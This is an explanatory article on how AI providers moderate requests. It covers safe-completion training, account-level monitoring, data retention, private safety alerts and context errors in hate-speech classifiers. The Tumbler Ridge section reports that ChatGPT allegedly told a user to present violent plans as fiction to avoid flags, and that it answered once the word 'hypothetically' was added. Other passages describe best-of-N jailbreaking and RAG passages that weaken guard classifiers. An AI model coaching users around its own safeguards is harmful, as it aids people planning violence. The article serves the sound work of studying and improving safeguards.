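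Comparisons of moderation products don't show whether classifiers use a stated purpose. *BELLS-O* left out borderline prompts, which are the ones where a purpose could change the right answer. A direct test would use pairs of requests that differ only in the reason given. It would need false reasons as well as true ones, so that a system couldn't score well by accepting every reason.

### Judging what the answer enables

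OpenAI instead judges a reply by what it would let someone do, whoever they are. Yuan and colleagues call this approach safe completion, and OpenAI used it to train GPT-5. Under the company's earlier policy on illicit behaviour, a model refused any prompt that asked for advice on wrongdoing or closely resembled such a request. The newer policy depends on "meaningful facilitation", which means that a reply would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act, whether through step-by-step guidance, troubleshooting, sensitive data or new ideas. Someone who asks for car thieves' most effective tactics can get a broad overview of well-known methods, but no instructions.

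During training, one scoring model rates how well each reply follows the safety policy and another rates how helpful it is. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and the reward is their product:

$$r = h \cdot s$$

where $h$ is helpfulness and $s$ is safety. The table applies the formula to four possible replies to the question about car thieves, with invented scores.

| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
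|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Overview with one usable detail | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Overview of well-known methods | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Refusing is safe but receives almost no reward, so the model learns to be as useful as the policy allows. The helpfulness score also includes indirect help, such as clearly explaining a refusal or suggesting a safer way to reach the same goal.

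The identical-input argument still applies to safe completion, since two people who send the same request get the same treatment, but safe completion reduces the damage by adding a third option, a general answer. In the earlier example of 1,000 requests, one of them malicious, answering them all does 10,000 units of harm and blocking them all loses 999 units of usefulness. If a general answer gives honest users 60 percent of what they wanted and does 1 percent of the harm of a full one, the total loss is about 400 units of usefulness plus 100 of harm, roughly half the loss from blocking.

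#### How well it worked

Yuan and colleagues compared safe completion with refusal training in a controlled experiment, using two versions of a model that differed only in training method. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5, although those models differ in many other respects. AI graders scored four replies from each model to each of the 9,000 prompts.

In the controlled experiment, safe completion made replies to dual-use prompts safer, while safety on benign and malicious prompts stayed about the same. From o3 to GPT-5 Thinking, safety rose by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones.

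In the controlled experiment, helpfulness rose most on malicious prompts, by more than one point on a four-point scale. The graders scored helpfulness only for replies they had already judged safe and gave bare refusals the lowest mark, so a model could gain a point by explaining the danger or suggesting a legal alternative.

Human reviewers reached similar conclusions on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, without seeing OpenAI's policy.

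| Comparison | Rated safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled: refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled: safe completion | 90% | 53% |
| o3 (refusal training) | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking (safe completion) | 90% | 56% |

The controlled rows are the better evidence for the method. The 3-point difference in safety is small, and the researchers describe the two versions as matching. The gain in helpfulness is much larger, so safe completion seems to have made the model more helpful without making it less safe. Reviewers still judged about one reply in ten to be unsafe or borderline unsafe.

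The researchers also tested the models on 620 prompts related to biological risks. In the controlled experiment, safe completion was as safe as refusal training and raised helpfulness by about half a point. Among unsafe answers, graders rated the potential harm as moderate or high in 14.7 percent of those from GPT-5 Thinking, compared with 42.7 percent of those from o3. These percentages don't measure how often either model gave an unsafe answer.

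#### Where a partial answer falls short

GPT-5 declined the technical version of the pyrogen request. It recommended the manufacturer's data sheet, certified firing systems and a licensed pyrotechnician, and offered to write out a circuit model without numbers. A professional who needed the calculation didn't get it. But the referral is still useful, because a supplier or a licensed pyrotechnician can find out who is asking, which the model can't.

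This approach works well when an overview is useful on its own, as it is to a student. It helps less when the useful part is also the dangerous part. If a model finds a security flaw and supplies only the repaired code, an attacker can compare it with the original and see where the flaw was.

Intent still matters under OpenAI's policy, but only as a reason for more caution. If someone writes "I want to blow up this building", the model should refuse to give even general information that it would give anyone else. The policy has no matching rule that allows more detail when someone states a good reason. This is consistent with admissions being stronger evidence of intent than reassurances, but it disadvantages people whose good reasons are true.

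Moderation classifiers can apply the same idea if they read replies. An exchange classifier could allow an overview of car theft but block instructions for it. The classifiers and the main model also have to be consistent. If a prompt classifier blocks every question about viruses, the main model can't answer even those it could have handled with a safe overview.

Some later research improves refusals without changing which requests the model refuses. *ALTSTEER* (2026), for example, describes a method that steers refusals towards an explanation and constructive alternatives. A person whom the model wrongly refuses would get a better explanation but still wouldn't get the answer.

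### The Tumbler Ridge case

Human reviewers can read more than a single message, but they also have to infer intent. On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and stepbrother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and a teaching assistant at a nearby school, and then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier and had considered telling the police, according to The Associated Press' *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect months ago* (2026).

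O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to the Canadian government that an automated system flagged the account in June 2025 and human reviewers then examined it. The reviewers had to decide whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer the case to the police. OpenAI closed the account but did not refer the case to the police, because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning".

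OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* explains that human review exists partly because automated systems can flag a concern "without fully capturing intent or nuance". Reviewers can read the surrounding conversation and look at behaviour over time, but they can't visit the user or talk to the family. The Canadian police had already dealt with Van Rootselaar over her mental health, according to the Associated Press, but they didn't have her conversations with ChatGPT. A referral would have put the two sets of facts together, though nobody can know whether it would have prevented the attack.

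Later reports make it harder to say that the reviewers simply lacked information. The ban followed a discussion of attacking a "famous real-world mall", according to a *Mother Jones* article that The Canadian Press (2026) summarised in September. The magazine didn't describe its sources. If the article is right, the reviewers knew of a possible target but couldn't verify whether she meant it.

OpenAI's staff disagreed about that. About a dozen of them debated the case, and some thought the messages pointed to real violence and urged the company's leaders to alert the police, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed by The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Faces New Lawsuits Linked to Shooting at Canadian School* (2026) reports that lawsuits against OpenAI allege an internal safety team recommended a referral and company leaders vetoed it.

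An amended complaint of December 8, 2026, alleges that the recommendation was rejected twice and that worries about OpenAI's reputation and valuation influenced the decision. OpenAI denies that such worries affected the decision, according to EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*. No court has ruled on the claims.

People who read the same messages may disagree about what they mean or about how sure to be before acting. Under the cost rule, if a needless police referral is 100 times as bad as a needless ban, and each action would prevent the same harm, a referral requires a probability of violence roughly 100 times as high. A company can therefore ban an account and decline to report it without contradicting itself. OpenAI said it set a high bar for referrals because alerting the police more broadly could cause unintended harm.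 Officers who go to the home of someone who is ill or was writing fiction may frighten them or make things worse.

OpenAI has since lowered that threshold. O'Leary wrote that the criteria now allow for users who don't discuss the target, means and timing of an attack, and that the company would refer the same account if it were discovered today. The new criteria let reviewers act on weaker evidence, so they should catch more people who are planning violence but also send the police to more people who aren't. The letter doesn't estimate either number, and a single case isn't enough to estimate them because it doesn't show how many other users wrote similar things and never hurt anyone.

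Van Rootselaar also had a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public. *Mother Jones* reported that ChatGPT advised her on that account to present violent scenarios as fiction so the system wouldn't flag her again. In one exchange, the chatbot at first declined to describe an attack on a college campus, then answered when she added the word "hypothetically". The December complaint also alleges that ChatGPT recommended the fictional framing. The word "hypothetically" should have counted for little, because a crime novelist and someone using fiction as a cover could both type it.

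Together, the conversations contained far more evidence than any one prompt. Van Rootselaar had played out the scenario with ChatGPT dozens of times, according to court documents cited in CBS News' *How ChatGPT helped fuel the Tumbler Ridge shooter's violent fantasies*. OpenAI said in a December filing that its model had declined more than 1,800 of her prompts and urged her to seek professional help in more than 500 messages. That suggests the safeguards often worked on individual messages, but it also means the model had repeatedly refused the same person.

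## History: earlier messages, sessions and accounts

A single prompt about violence is weak evidence that its author plans to hurt someone, because novelists and curious teenagers write such prompts too. More than 1,800 refused prompts from one person are much stronger evidence, but a classifier can use them only if the provider records earlier prompts and links them to the same person.

The current conversation is the easiest history to read, because the software usually sends the model all earlier messages with each new one. An exchange classifier can read the same text, and the provider doesn't have to store anything afterwards. Some classifiers receive less. OpenAI says its Moderation API keeps none of the content it checks, so the API can't connect two messages unless the developer submits them together.

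To connect one person's separate sessions, a provider has to store records of them. By default, OpenAI keeps logs of API traffic for up to 30 days to detect abuse, and these logs can include prompts, replies and classifier outputs.

Activity spread across accounts, such as Van Rootselaar's two, is the hardest to connect. Attackers can also divide work among AI agents. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an operation against about 50 organisations in which one agent delegated attack tasks to others and kept stolen credentials between sessions.

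### How weak evidence adds up

Suppose there is one attacker for every 10,000 honest users, and attackers are three times as likely as honest users to send a certain kind of message. Each such message triples the odds that its sender is an attacker:

$$\text{odds after } n \text{ messages} = \frac{1}{10{,}000} \times 3^n$$

| Messages | Odds | Probability of an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 to 10,000 | 0.03% |
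| 4 | 81 to 10,000 | 0.8% |
| 6 | 729 to 10,000 | 7% |
| 8 | 6,561 to 10,000 | 40% |
| 9 | 19,683 to 10,000 | 66% |

A classifier that judges each message separately gives each of the nine messages a probability of 0.03 percent. If the provider acts on any probability above 1 percent, all nine messages get through. With a classifier that combines the evidence across messages, the provider would act at the fifth message.

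The calculation counts every message as new evidence, but someone working on one problem asks many follow-up questions, which reveal little that the first question didn't. If four of the eight messages add nothing, the probability is 0.8 percent instead of 40 percent, and a system that treated all eight as independent would overstate the risk by a factor of about fifty.

This arithmetic needs only one number per account, so a provider could in principle store the running odds and delete the text. But the meaning of one message can depend on another. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gives the example of someone who asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation and, in a later one, about remote access or what security tools can detect. The second question is more worrying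 if it concerns the same company, but a running score wouldn't contain the company's name.

### The professional who fits the pattern

A security tester might ask every question in Houze's example, because she has to find the weakness, see whether it allows remote access, and check whether her client's security tools would detect an attack. Her history helps distinguish her from an ordinary user, but not from an attacker.

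To see how much this matters, divide the 10,000 honest users into 20 security professionals and 9,980 others. Professionals send the suspicious kind of message as often as attackers do, three times as often as everyone else. After eight messages, the probability that the sender is an attacker is

$$\frac{1 \times 3^8}{1 \times 3^8 + 20 \times 3^8 + 9{,}980} \approx 4.4\%$$

The probability that the sender is a professional is about 89 percent. Further messages of the same kind do little to identify an attacker, because the probability that the sender is one cannot exceed 1 in 21, or 4.8 percent. The earlier figure of 40 percent was so high because it was calculated as if all honest users were equally unlikely to send such messages.

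The identical-input argument therefore applies to histories as well as to single requests. More history helps distinguish attackers from professionals only where they behave differently. For example, a tester may spend weeks on one client's systems, while an attacker tries hundreds of companies in a weekend. Even that evidence is imperfect, because some honest researchers look for flaws in many companies' products to earn rewards.

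History can also lower suspicion. If someone has spent two years repairing the same program, a question about its flaws is probably part of that work. But anyone who steals that person's login gets the good record too. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that requests made with a stolen key look ordinary one at a time. A provider can detect the theft by comparing them with a record of the account's normal activity.

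### Checks on every request from an account

With GPT-5.6, if an account has recently sent many cybersecurity or biology requests that OpenAI's automated systems identify as potentially risky, additional checks may run on everything it sends to Sol or Terra, whatever the subject. The rule can apply across ChatGPT and Codex. A penetration tester whose Codex requests were flagged on Friday might therefore have to wait for a safety check on Saturday when asking ChatGPT to improve a wedding speech.

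Checking the speech takes some of the tester's time, which is milder than being rerouted to a weaker model, as Codex users were in February. The checks are temporary, but new activity that looks risky can extend them, and OpenAI gives no standard duration. The checks might never end for someone whose job produces such requests every day. If they lasted a week, for example, one wrongly flagged request every Monday could keep them running.

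When OpenAI wrongly considers a professional higher-risk, GPT-6 Astra refuses more of their cybersecurity requests, so they lose time and also get fewer answers.

### Suspending one user or a whole organisation

When a company builds a product on OpenAI's API, thousands of people may send requests through one account. The company can tag each request with a safety identifier, a code unique to the end user who sent it. OpenAI uses these codes when deciding whom to suspend from the models it rates as High or Critical for cybersecurity.

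If suspicious activity passes OpenAI's thresholds and the customer organisation hasn't supplied identifiers for its users, OpenAI may temporarily cut off the whole organisation. One user of a coding assistant could then interrupt the work of 5,000 others. If the organisation has supplied identifiers, OpenAI may suspend only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. OpenAI's guide mentions the review and warnings only for individual users, so it is unclear whether an organisation without identifiers would get them too.

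The identifiers also make the evidence more accurate. If 5,000 people share an account and nine of them each send one suspicious message, a system that can't tell them apart might add up the messages as if they came from one person. By the earlier arithmetic, it would put the probability of an attacker at 66 percent, although the probability for each sender is 0.03 percent. The system could also miss a real attacker, whose nine messages would be a tiny share of the traffic from 5,000 people.

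An attacker can get around the identifiers by opening several accounts with the coding assistant, since each account would have its own identifier. Linking those accounts is largely up to the company that runs the assistant, which may know about a shared payment card or device that OpenAI doesn't.

### Long conversations

In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, because parts of the model's safety training may degrade as the exchange grows. In its example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a crisis line when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages it could give an answer that goes against its safeguards.

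This statement concerns the main model's behaviour. A separate classifier that reads only the latest message wouldn't weaken in the same way, but it would miss any pattern across messages. An exchange classifier receives the pattern as part of its input but has to detect it in a growing amount of text.

A harmful answer late in a conversation may mean only that the user had more chances, not that the safeguards weakened. If a model wrongly answers a constant 0.5 percent of harmful requests, someone who makes 200 has a 63 percent chance of getting at least one answer. A test for weakening should therefore make the same request at the start of a conversation and again after hundreds of messages, then compare the failure rates. It should also vary the topic of those messages, since a long argument over the forbidden request may have a different effect from a long chat about cooking.

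Google DeepMind's experiments with activation probes showed that a well-designed classifier can find a harmful request buried in one very long prompt. The experiments didn't test what happens when a person wears down a model's refusals over many turns.

Long tasks can also cause false alarms. When OpenAI was preparing to release Astra, it warned that its safeguards might slow, pause or stop legitimate long-running agent tasks. It published no rate for these errors.

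### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Many businesses don't want an AI provider to keep their conversations. Banks, hospitals and law firms often use zero data retention, under which the provider discards prompts and replies after processing them. A classifier can still check each request, but the provider can't compare it with earlier ones.

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30 days of retention for Mythos-class models, which include Fable. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly reworded versions of a prompt until the model answers one. A single version may look like an odd question, but hundreds together are hard to explain innocently. Espionage and extortion campaigns can also be visible only across many requests.

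The rule affected organisations that had arranged zero retention, but not people on consumer plans, whose conversations Anthropic already kept. By default, no Anthropic employee can read these organisations' stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can read them through a controlled process, for instance after an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it.

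Anthropic expected the rule to be unpopular. In a risk report quoted by Axios, the company wrote that the rule could "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors didn't do the same, but called it essential for detecting attacks that span several requests.

By Anthropic's account, customers generally accepted the security argument, but many in regulated industries still found the rule difficult to work under. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that a bank that lets another company store its data may have to notify its own customers and update contracts. Other rules limit who may see privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports, and they would still treat an approved reviewer at Anthropic as an outsider.

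Anthropic argues for storing data for "a meaningful period of time" but, as Help Net Security notes, doesn't show why that period should be 30 days. A fixed window can miss slow attackers. If the attacker in the earlier example sent one message every ten days, a 30-day window would usually hold three messages, and the estimated probability would stay at about 0.3 percent. A longer window would catch slower attackers, but it would also expose more private data in a breach.

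### Monitoring without the provider's staff

On August 19, OpenAI previewed a system called Private Safety Processing. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes software that looks for patterns across related interactions while the customer keeps the content in its own storage. When the software detects a risk, the customer receives the full alert. OpenAI receives only the alert's category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account.

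Anthropic announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on September 1. Its software analyses a rolling window of traffic for serious misuse, including attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and signs of stolen credentials. It sends what it flags to the customer's own staff. Customer-owned storage, customer-held encryption keys and fully automated review are separate options, so a customer must choose all three to get the most private version.

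| Arrangement | Who stores the content | Who sees a flag | Who can review the content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 30-day retention | Anthropic, or the cloud provider on some platforms | Anthropic's safety systems and approved reviewers | Approved reviewers |
| OpenAI's zero retention with Private Safety Processing | The customer | The customer; OpenAI sees category and severity | The customer |
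| OpenAI's private retention with Private Safety Processing | OpenAI, in encrypted form | The customer; OpenAI sees category and severity | The customer; OpenAI staff only if the law requires it |
| Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, with all options on | The customer | The customer | The customer |

Even under zero retention, OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for manual review, because the law requires it to report apparent abuse material.

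#### The rollout

OpenAI began rolling out its system in phases on September 22, according to *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, an article by the technology consultancy Convective. OpenAI had promised a technical white paper for September, and its developer documentation now refers customers to an appendix of that paper.

Anthropic's system entered public beta in November. Pogorelec reports that it is available through Anthropic's own platform, Amazon and Google, and that support for Microsoft's Foundry is still to come. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's managed service, the cloud company runs the safeguards itself. That is a large change from June, when AWS told customers who wanted Fable 5 to turn on a setting that let AWS share their data with Anthropic.

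Anthropic temporarily gave eligible customers zero retention on Fable 5 and 5.1. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, this exemption ends on Bedrock on December 31, 2026, after which AWS will keep traffic for up to 30 days for automated checks. Anthropic had called retention essential, yet for several months it let some large customers use the same models without it. It may have judged that established banks and manufacturers were unlikely to misuse the models, but someone who stole a bank's credentials still could.

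#### What the software has to keep

Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, says in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that a system can't detect behaviour over time unless it keeps some information, so zero retention doesn't mean that no record exists.

According to Convective, when a safety classifier refers an exchange or a sampling rule selects it, the software in OpenAI's design encrypts the exchange and keeps it in the customer's storage for 30 days. OpenAI keeps an index and a reference to the file, but no copy.

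How well this catches slow attacks depends on how readily the classifier refers an exchange. Consider the attacker whose messages each look 0.03 percent likely to be malicious. If the classifier refers none of them and the software samples 5 percent of traffic, there is only about a 6 percent chance that it will store at least two of the first eight. If the classifier refers everything about cybersecurity, the software will probably store all eight. The first classifier in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 cascade does refer everything about cybersecurity, but OpenAI didn't specify in its announcement of Private Safety Processing which kind of classifier refers exchanges for storage.

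Neither company's announcement gives a recall or a false positive rate for its new system. Customers will need both rates because they now have to staff the alert queue. Anthropic's alerts, called Safety Cases, contain no prompts or replies, so customers' analysts have to look up the conversation in their own records. Gogia thinks zero retention moves the burden of investigation to the customer.

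#### Trust and appeals

Gogia considers the design workable but thinks it will be hard to verify. A bank has to trust that the monitoring software sends out only an alert and never the text. Sai Deep Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds this kind of infrastructure, proposes technical proof as well as promises. The abstract of his talk, *Improving Safety with Privacy*, lists methods such as remote attestation, which lets an outsider check what software a machine is running. It also lists appeals, incidents and software updates among the unsolved problems.

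Appeals are difficult because OpenAI can act on an alert without having seen the conversation. A customer who thinks the alert is wrong can share the relevant messages, but a law firm may be unable to do so without breaking a client's confidence, and would then have to appeal without the best evidence.

Sending alerts to the customer works well against an intruder with a stolen key, a dishonest employee or an agent that exceeds its instructions, since the customer wants to stop all three. It works badly if the customer is the attacker, because the alert about the wider pattern would go to the people responsible for it. Classifiers would still check each request.

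OpenAI has more options here because it also learns the category and severity of each alert. It also reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from specific customers when it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. It can then keep content that its classifiers flag and have staff read it. OpenAI has to notify the customer in writing first, which gives an attacker time to move to another account.

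## Setting: speaker, audience, product and surrounding material

A provider could store every message a person has sent and still misjudge the next one, because the same words can serve different purposes in different settings. A man might send "I know where you live" to his former wife as a threat, and she might then copy it into a police statement as evidence.

A request's setting includes the speaker, who may not be the person typing, and the audience. It also includes the product where the exchange takes place and the surrounding material the model reads, such as files and search results. For an AI agent, it includes the computers on which commands run. A classifier may lack a fact about any of these, use it badly or be unable to verify it.

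### Quoting hate to condemn it

People who reply to a racist post often repeat part of it. Researchers call replies that condemn the quoted abuse counter-speech. Philosophers distinguish using words from mentioning them, and these replies only mention the abuse.

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) built *HateCheck*, one of the first systematic tests of this distinction. They interviewed staff at 16 organisations that work on online hate, then wrote 3,728 short cases for 29 tests, 18 with hateful statements and 11 with harmless statements in similar wording. For example, "I love immigrants" is the harmless partner of "I hate immigrants". A classifier that reacts mainly to particular words will catch most of the hateful cases but also wrongly flag many of their harmless partners.

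The table gives the share of cases that each system classified correctly. BERT is an early language model, and the researchers tested two versions trained to detect hate speech. SiftNinja was a commercial moderation service.

| Type of statement | Correct label | Two BERT models | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open hatred of a group | Hateful | 88.6% / 90.7% | 98.6% | 7.9% |
| Hate that uses a slur | Hateful | 60.4% / 41.0% | 66.0% | 50.0% |
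| Reclaimed slur | Harmless | 39.5% / 33.3% | 28.4% | 18.5% |
| Counter-speech that quotes hate | Harmless | 26.6% / 32.9% | 15.6% | 79.8% |
| "No [group] deserves to die" and similar | Harmless | 12.8% / 12.0% | 3.8% | 96.2% |

Perspective flagged about 84 percent of the sentences that quoted hate to denounce it. SiftNinja let most of these sentences through, but it also let through 92 percent of openly hateful ones, so it probably wasn't recognising counter-speech.

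The classifiers made these errors even though the text contained enough information to label each case correctly. Röttger and colleagues left out cases that need context from outside the text, and the people who checked the labels agreed almost perfectly.

Language models later reduced the problem. In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 on replies that rebutted hateful statements. GPT-4 mistook mention of the hateful language for use in 20 percent of cases and, in a separate test, misclassified 8.9 percent of the replies as hateful.

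GPT-4 flagged replies more often when it had confused use with mention. Across hate speech and misinformation together, it flagged 15.8 percent of those replies and 4.5 percent of the others. Prompts that explained the distinction reduced the errors, which is consistent with the text already containing the information needed to draw it. The commercial services that Hartmann and colleagues audited also flagged too much counter-speech.

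### Dialect and the people who label it

In 2019, two studies found that hate speech classifiers treated African American English as more offensive than other English. In an example from *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019), Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6 percent and "I saw his ass yesterday", which means the same thing in that dialect, a score of 95 percent.

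Sap and colleagues trained a classifier on a widely used set of labelled tweets. The classifier wrongly marked 46.3 percent of inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0 percent of those in English associated with white speakers. The researchers inferred the dialect from each tweet's vocabulary. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019), Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber found systematic racial bias in all five Twitter datasets they tested.

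The people who labelled the training data were part of the cause. In an experiment by Sap and colleagues, annotators judged that 42.5 percent of tweets in African American English could offend someone, compared with 33.1 percent among annotators who were told the dialect. Three quarters of the annotators were white, and some may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced.

The annotators were missing information about the speaker, and a classifier trained on their labels learns the resulting mistakes. The 46.3 percent figure may understate the problem, because the test counted the classifier's flag as correct when annotators had wrongly labelled a harmless tweet as offensive.

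### Reclaimed slurs

Some members of a group use slurs for their own group among themselves, with affection or pride. Whether a particular use is friendly depends on who is speaking and to whom, and a single post often reveals neither.

Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, asked 21 people to judge posts containing a slur against their own group. The study covered three slurs, with 100 posts for each. Agreement among the annotators was 0.06 for the slur aimed at Black people, 0.15 for the one aimed at LGBTQ people and 0.21 for the one aimed at women, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

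The researchers recruited a small sample through organisations for people who work in AI. Still, agreement was much lower than the near-perfect agreement on HateCheck's invented sentences. Interviews suggested that the annotators' experiences contributed to the disagreement, and the posts gave few clues about identity or intent. Hiring annotators from the affected group therefore doesn't guarantee a clear label.

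The annotators also said whether they would report each post if an insider had written it, and again if an outsider had. For two of the three slurs, Perspective's scores matched the answers about outsiders more closely. Perspective would therefore tend to score a friendly post by an insider as if an outsider had written it.

Newer systems still have this problem. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested Perspective and eight language-model systems on the same 300 posts. The systems' agreement with the annotators' majority was close to chance, and was lowest for the slur against Black people. WildGuard, an open classifier for chatbot conversations, flagged every reclaimed use of a slur.

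About 59 percent of the posts were reclaimed uses, so a system that labeled every post "reclaimed" would be right that often. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation model did better, and only after the researchers added definitions to the prompt. The moderation model's result is puzzling because OpenAI's moderation service doesn't accept instructions.

The definitions helped some models and made others worse. When the researchers told Google's ShieldGemma that reclaimed language was allowed, its estimated probability of a violation fell by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed posts and 0.06 for derogatory ones. Chance and Chang conclude that the model didn't get better at telling the two apart. The larger drop for reclaimed posts suggests that it may have improved a little, while missing more real abuse.

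The comparison also seems to have given the human annotators an advantage. They classified each use assuming that its author belonged to the group. The prompts, as Chance and Chang describe them, contained the task and sometimes definitions, but not this assumption. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from missing input rather than poor judgment.

Guessing the speaker's identity may not be enough. *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE* (Tedeschini and Fasulo, 2026) combined a hate speech model with one meant to detect signs of the author's identity. On Italian and Spanish posts, the combination performed statistically comparably to a strong model without the identity component. To identify speakers with more certainty, a platform would have to record people's race or sexuality, which could put them at risk. If it relied on what users say about themselves, a hostile outsider could claim to belong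 to the group.

### Fiction

None of HateCheck's 29 tests covers fiction, although a novelist may need to write a convincing racist or murderer. A classifier given only one line of dialogue may have no evidence that the line comes from a story. If the classifier is given the whole chapter and still flags the villain's threats, it is more likely to have failed to use the context.

A fictional frame matters more for some harms than for others. A threat between two characters doesn't frighten a real victim, but a reader can copy a working exploit out of a story and run it. A classifier could therefore give the frame a lot of weight when it judges dialogue and almost none when it judges technical instructions.

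Even for violent scenes, nobody can verify the fictional framing from the text, and it may be a cover, as it allegedly was in the Tumbler Ridge case. A provider that always ignored fictional framing would catch more users who hide behind it, but would make the product nearly useless to crime writers.

### The product

Suppose someone asks how much of a common painkiller would kill an adult. In a hospital tool, a nurse treating an overdose may need the figure at once. A children's app should withhold the figure and offer help. In a service for novelists, the story probably works without the figure. An explicit love scene may be ordinary work for an adult novelist but should not appear in the children's app.

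The text of the question is the same in all three products, so a classifier needs other information to tell which product it is running in. The most obvious source is the system prompt, the instructions that a developer gives the model before the user's first message. OpenAI's Moderation API receives only what the developer submits, which may not include the system prompt. The checks on Fable models cover everything the model reads, which should include the system prompt, although Anthropic's list of examples doesn't mention it.

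A developer can also give the classifier a policy written for the product, as with gpt-oss-safeguard. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) argues for this approach because what counts as safe depends on the users, the region, the local rules and the application.

Many models don't follow such policies well. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 language models as safety judges, first with an ordinary safety policy and then with altered versions. One version allowed any mention of self-harm and banned any mention of sexual content. Another banned even neutral information on every sensitive subject. Across 779 prompts in four languages, the new policies should have changed more than 15 percent of the verdicts, but the judges changed only about 5 percent.

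The judges were also about as accurate with no policy as with the ordinary one. They had apparently learned similar rules in training and were mostly applying those. A developer who tested only an ordinary policy could easily conclude that a judge was following it.

The researchers then replaced the labels "safe" and "unsafe" with "1" and "2" and removed any mention of safety, but kept the same rules. The judges changed more than twice as many verdicts. They could evidently apply much of the new policy, but the word "unsafe" biased them towards the old one. A stricter written policy for a children's app may therefore block much less than its author expects.

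Following the instructions more closely would create a different risk, because a provider can't confirm that they describe the real product. Anyone with an API account can write "You assist nurses in a poison treatment unit". The provider may know who pays for the account, but it usually can't see the finished product or the person using it. Even if a hospital describes its product honestly, a patient's relative could pick up the ward's tablet.

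As with stated purposes, false claims about the setting are dangerous mainly when they would loosen the filtering. A provider can accept a request for stricter filtering without proof, because someone trying to find out a lethal dose gains nothing by pretending to run a children's app.

#### The person who reads the answer

A product may also serve people with very different needs. *Challenges of Evaluating LLM Safety for User Welfare* (2026) examines advice on health and money from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For highly vulnerable users, evaluators who didn't know the user's circumstances rated the answers 5 out of 7 for safety, while evaluators who did know them rated the same answers 3 out of 7.

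A diet plan reasonable for most adults could be dangerous for someone recovering from an eating disorder. If that person asks an ordinary question about losing weight without mentioning the disorder, a classifier that reads only the exchange has no way to detect the risk. The user's age can matter in the same way.

Giving a safety classifier information about the user may not be enough for it to judge correctly. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* introduces a test in which the right answer depends on the user's profile. Alloula and colleagues, who review the work, report that common safety judges such as Llama Guard missed a very large share of the unsafe cases even with the profile.

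### Files, memory and search results

Much of what a model reads comes from someone other than the user, and Fable's checks cover that material too. A security analyst might ask for a two-line summary of an incident report whose appendix contains the attacker's code. The request is harmless, but the classifier also reads the appendix and may block the summary.

This resembles the problem with counter-speech because the report mentions malicious code that the analyst doesn't intend to use. The classifier has the relevant text but may misjudge its role. The software that assembles the prompt can distinguish between file contents and text the user typed. Anthropic's help page doesn't specify whether the classifiers receive or use that information.

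The user may also struggle to find the cause. If the trigger is in a file or a stored memory, editing the request won't remove it. A memory could cause the same problem in later conversations about unrelated subjects, for as long as the model keeps reading it.

Surrounding material can also hide harm. Many assistants search a collection of documents and add the results to the user's question, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested how this affects three versions of Llama Guard and two general gpt-oss models prompted to classify content. The researchers added five Wikipedia passages to each of 6,795 harmful requests and compared the classifiers' verdicts with and without the passages.

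The passages changed an average of 10.9 percent of verdicts on requests, and 72 percent of those changes were from right to wrong. Llama Guard 4 was the least stable, changing its verdict on 24 percent of the requests. About 90 percent of those changes were mistakes, so on balance it missed about 19 more harmful requests in every 100.

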